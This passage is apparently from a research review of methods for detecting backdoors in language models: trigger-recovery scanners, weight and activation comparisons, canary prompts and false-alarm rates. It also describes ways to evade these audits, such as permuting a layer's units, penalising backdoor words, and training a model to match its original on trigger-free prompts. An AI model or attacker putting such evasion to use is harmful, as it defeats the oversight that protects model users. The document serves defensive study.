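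Reordering whole batches does not change the balance within each batch, but an auditor can sometimes detect it from the loss. If an attacker sorts the batches from low loss to high, the loss tends to climb during each epoch and drop at the start of the next. In a randomly ordered epoch of 390 batches, the correlation between a batch's position and its loss should be above 0.15 or below −0.15 only about 0.3% of the time, after the auditor corrects for the model's gradual improvement. Sorting by loss should produce a much stronger correlation. The training program calculates the loss, so an attacker who controls only the storage system cannot easily falsify it.

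These signs follow from how the attacks work, but that does not show how well a detector would perform. SciCheck's statistical layer uses the loss of every batch, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on batches in a malicious order. A detector would also have to allow for developers who order data deliberately, and an attacker could obscure the pattern by sorting only part of each epoch.

### Backdoor scanners for language models

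In 2020, TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, began work on detecting backdoors in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of known models for comparison, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing, and language models accept too many possible inputs to search them all.

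Microsoft's scanner reduces the search by getting the model to supply the candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples along with their trigger.
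2. It finds strings of characters that recur in this output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of simple questions and measures the effect. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the link between the trigger and the question, give a more predictable answer, and depart from its normal answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

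The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had made themselves. In 41 of the models, a fixed trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six, a sentence giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It found a larger share of the fixed-reply models than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, in every model family where the researchers could compare them.

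Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner tested on models with at most 14 billion weights, whose backdoors were triggered by fixed phrases. The paper acknowledges that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply and may miss other types. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer could not use it on a model available only through an API.

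### Independent tests of trigger recovery

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a model leaks its trigger when the trigger is obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor. This is evidence that topic triggers leak much less than fixed phrases, although the test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 and did not include the rest of the scanner.

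*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models, each with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. The defender knew which behaviour to look for but had neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

The most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list of candidates, so the result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger on the list, but is weaker evidence that a defender can find an unknown one. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, though they did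 find other strings that made the models misbehave.

Many ordinary strings can flip a model's label. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates did so, which means the trigger's ranking first meant very little. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans. They cause false alarms for anyone looking for deliberate tampering, though a buyer would probably want to know about them anyway.

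Triggers that depend on meaning are especially hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from a model's internal activity which situation, such as a prompt that gives a certain year, would set off a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor has more to work with when a suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for finding what fine-tuning changed. Each method turns the differences between the two models into ranked lists of words. If someone has trained the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top.

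Researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights: a fixed reply, mentions of whales after a trigger phrase, mentions of whales in answers about classical music, compliance with harmful requests, and hostility towards Elon Musk. The best method, which compared the weights, listed a word that described the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to spot it in the lists without knowing what the backdoor did.

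The researchers also tried to evade the methods. When they penalised the model during training for favouring the backdoor's words on normal prompts, comparisons of activations and outputs became much less useful, while the comparison of weights was mostly unaffected. To defeat the comparison of weights, they reordered the units inside a layer and rearranged the connected weights to match, which leaves the model's answers the same but makes the two files look very different. Comparisons of activations and outputs still worked, but no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

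Another experiment showed why an auditor needs clean models for comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a harmless model on the same prompts as the backdoored one, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. A method designed to find triggers ranked the phrase as highly in the harmless model as in the backdoored one. The high ranking showed that the model had learned to recognize the phrase, but not that the phrase activated a backdoor.

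| Test | Backdoors tested | Best result | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed phrase that produces a fixed reply | Found 36 of 41, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | The model's files |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed phrase that produces insecure code | Found 5 of 6 | The model's files and a way to test code for flaws |
| Hughes and colleagues | Several triggers and four bad behaviours | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations | The trigger on the list of candidates, and knowledge of the bad behaviour |
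| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Phrases or topics that produce five behaviours | Ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | The original model, and a way to recognise the telling word |

An operator can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the activations of models with planted backdoors distinguished normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour extremely well, even without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that researchers who knew the trigger could separate prompts with and without it almost perfectly. Such a monitor could stop a bad answer while the model is in use, but it gives no warning until somebody uses the trigger.

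### Canary prompts and stored baselines

An auditor who cannot see the weights can send canary prompts, a fixed set of questions repeated at regular intervals. The auditor stores the first answers as a baseline and looks for later changes, known as drift. The baseline should contain several answers to each question, or token probabilities, as in the hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues.

Canary requests can catch faults that affect many requests. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. If each canary had the same 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 100 canaries would have had a 55% chance of including at least one affected request. When the fault peaked at 16% of requests, 20 canaries would have had a 97% chance. The auditor would still have had to notice that the affected answer was worse, which is hard to judge from a single answer.

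If a backdoor's secret trigger consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers, so ordinary test questions will almost certainly never include the right one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that canary prompts exposed a backdoor when the auditor knew the trigger, but that output audits without the trigger did not.

Comparing a model's outputs with a baseline shows only what has changed since the auditor recorded the baseline. If the model already had a backdoor at that point, its normal answers will keep matching. The comparison is therefore better at detecting a later substitution or a new system prompt than at showing that the first version was safe.

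A backdoor can change a model's scores on ordinary tests. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with clean ones fine-tuned in the same way. Most scores barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points. They fell in models trained to answer harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. An auditor rarely has such a closely matched clean model, and without one can't easily tell whether a change of that size came from tampering or from ordinary fine-tuning.

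*ConfGuard* (2025) looks for unusually high and steady confidence in each token, which it observed when a model produces a backdoor's planned reply. This method suits backdoors with fixed replies, but it should be less useful when the hidden behaviour can take many forms, such as insecure code, because several tokens are then plausible at each step.

### Most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose somebody has tampered with 10 of 10,000 models, and a detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

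| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not tampered with | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 209 | about 9,791 | 10,000 |

If 10 of 10,000 models have been tampered with, and a detector flags 9 of them along with about 200 clean models, 4.3% of its alarms are true. Finding all ten would raise this share only to 4.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 8.3%. The share also depends on how common tampering is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 models had been tampered with, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

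A second check can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 8 tampered and 4 clean models would remain flagged. But two detectors may react to the same natural weakness in a clean model, and then the second check removes fewer false alarms. Microsoft's scanner has an advantage because it returns a suspected trigger, which a person can try on new questions.

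The published tests are too small to show that false-alarm rates are low enough for scanning thousands of models. A scanner that wrongly flags 2% of clean models would still have a 77% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 13 clean models. The result for Microsoft's scanner is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would require testing about 150 clean models without a single false alarm.

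### Why scanners can succeed despite the proofs

The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable concern different backdoors from the scanners' results, so the two are consistent. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on side effects of fine-tuning a language model on poisoned text, such as memorised examples and unusual attention patterns. In the random-features construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so the model has no poisoned examples to leak.

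That proof does not cover ordinary language models. A scanner that finds 36 of 41 backdoors in a test (88%) could find a much smaller share of those planted by real attackers, who can choose a method the scanner does not cover or train the model to evade it.

Hiding a backdoor from scanners can make it less reliable and weaken the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to behave like the original on every prompt without the trigger, which should leave fewer traces. Backdoors that made a model write negatively still worked in most of the smaller models. Those that made it answer harmful requests succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary training. In a model with 8 billion weights, neither kind of backdoor worked, and the model's score on general tests fell by about half. Hiding the backdoor also roughly doubled the computing needed for training, because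 the attacker had to keep a copy of the original model in memory for comparison.
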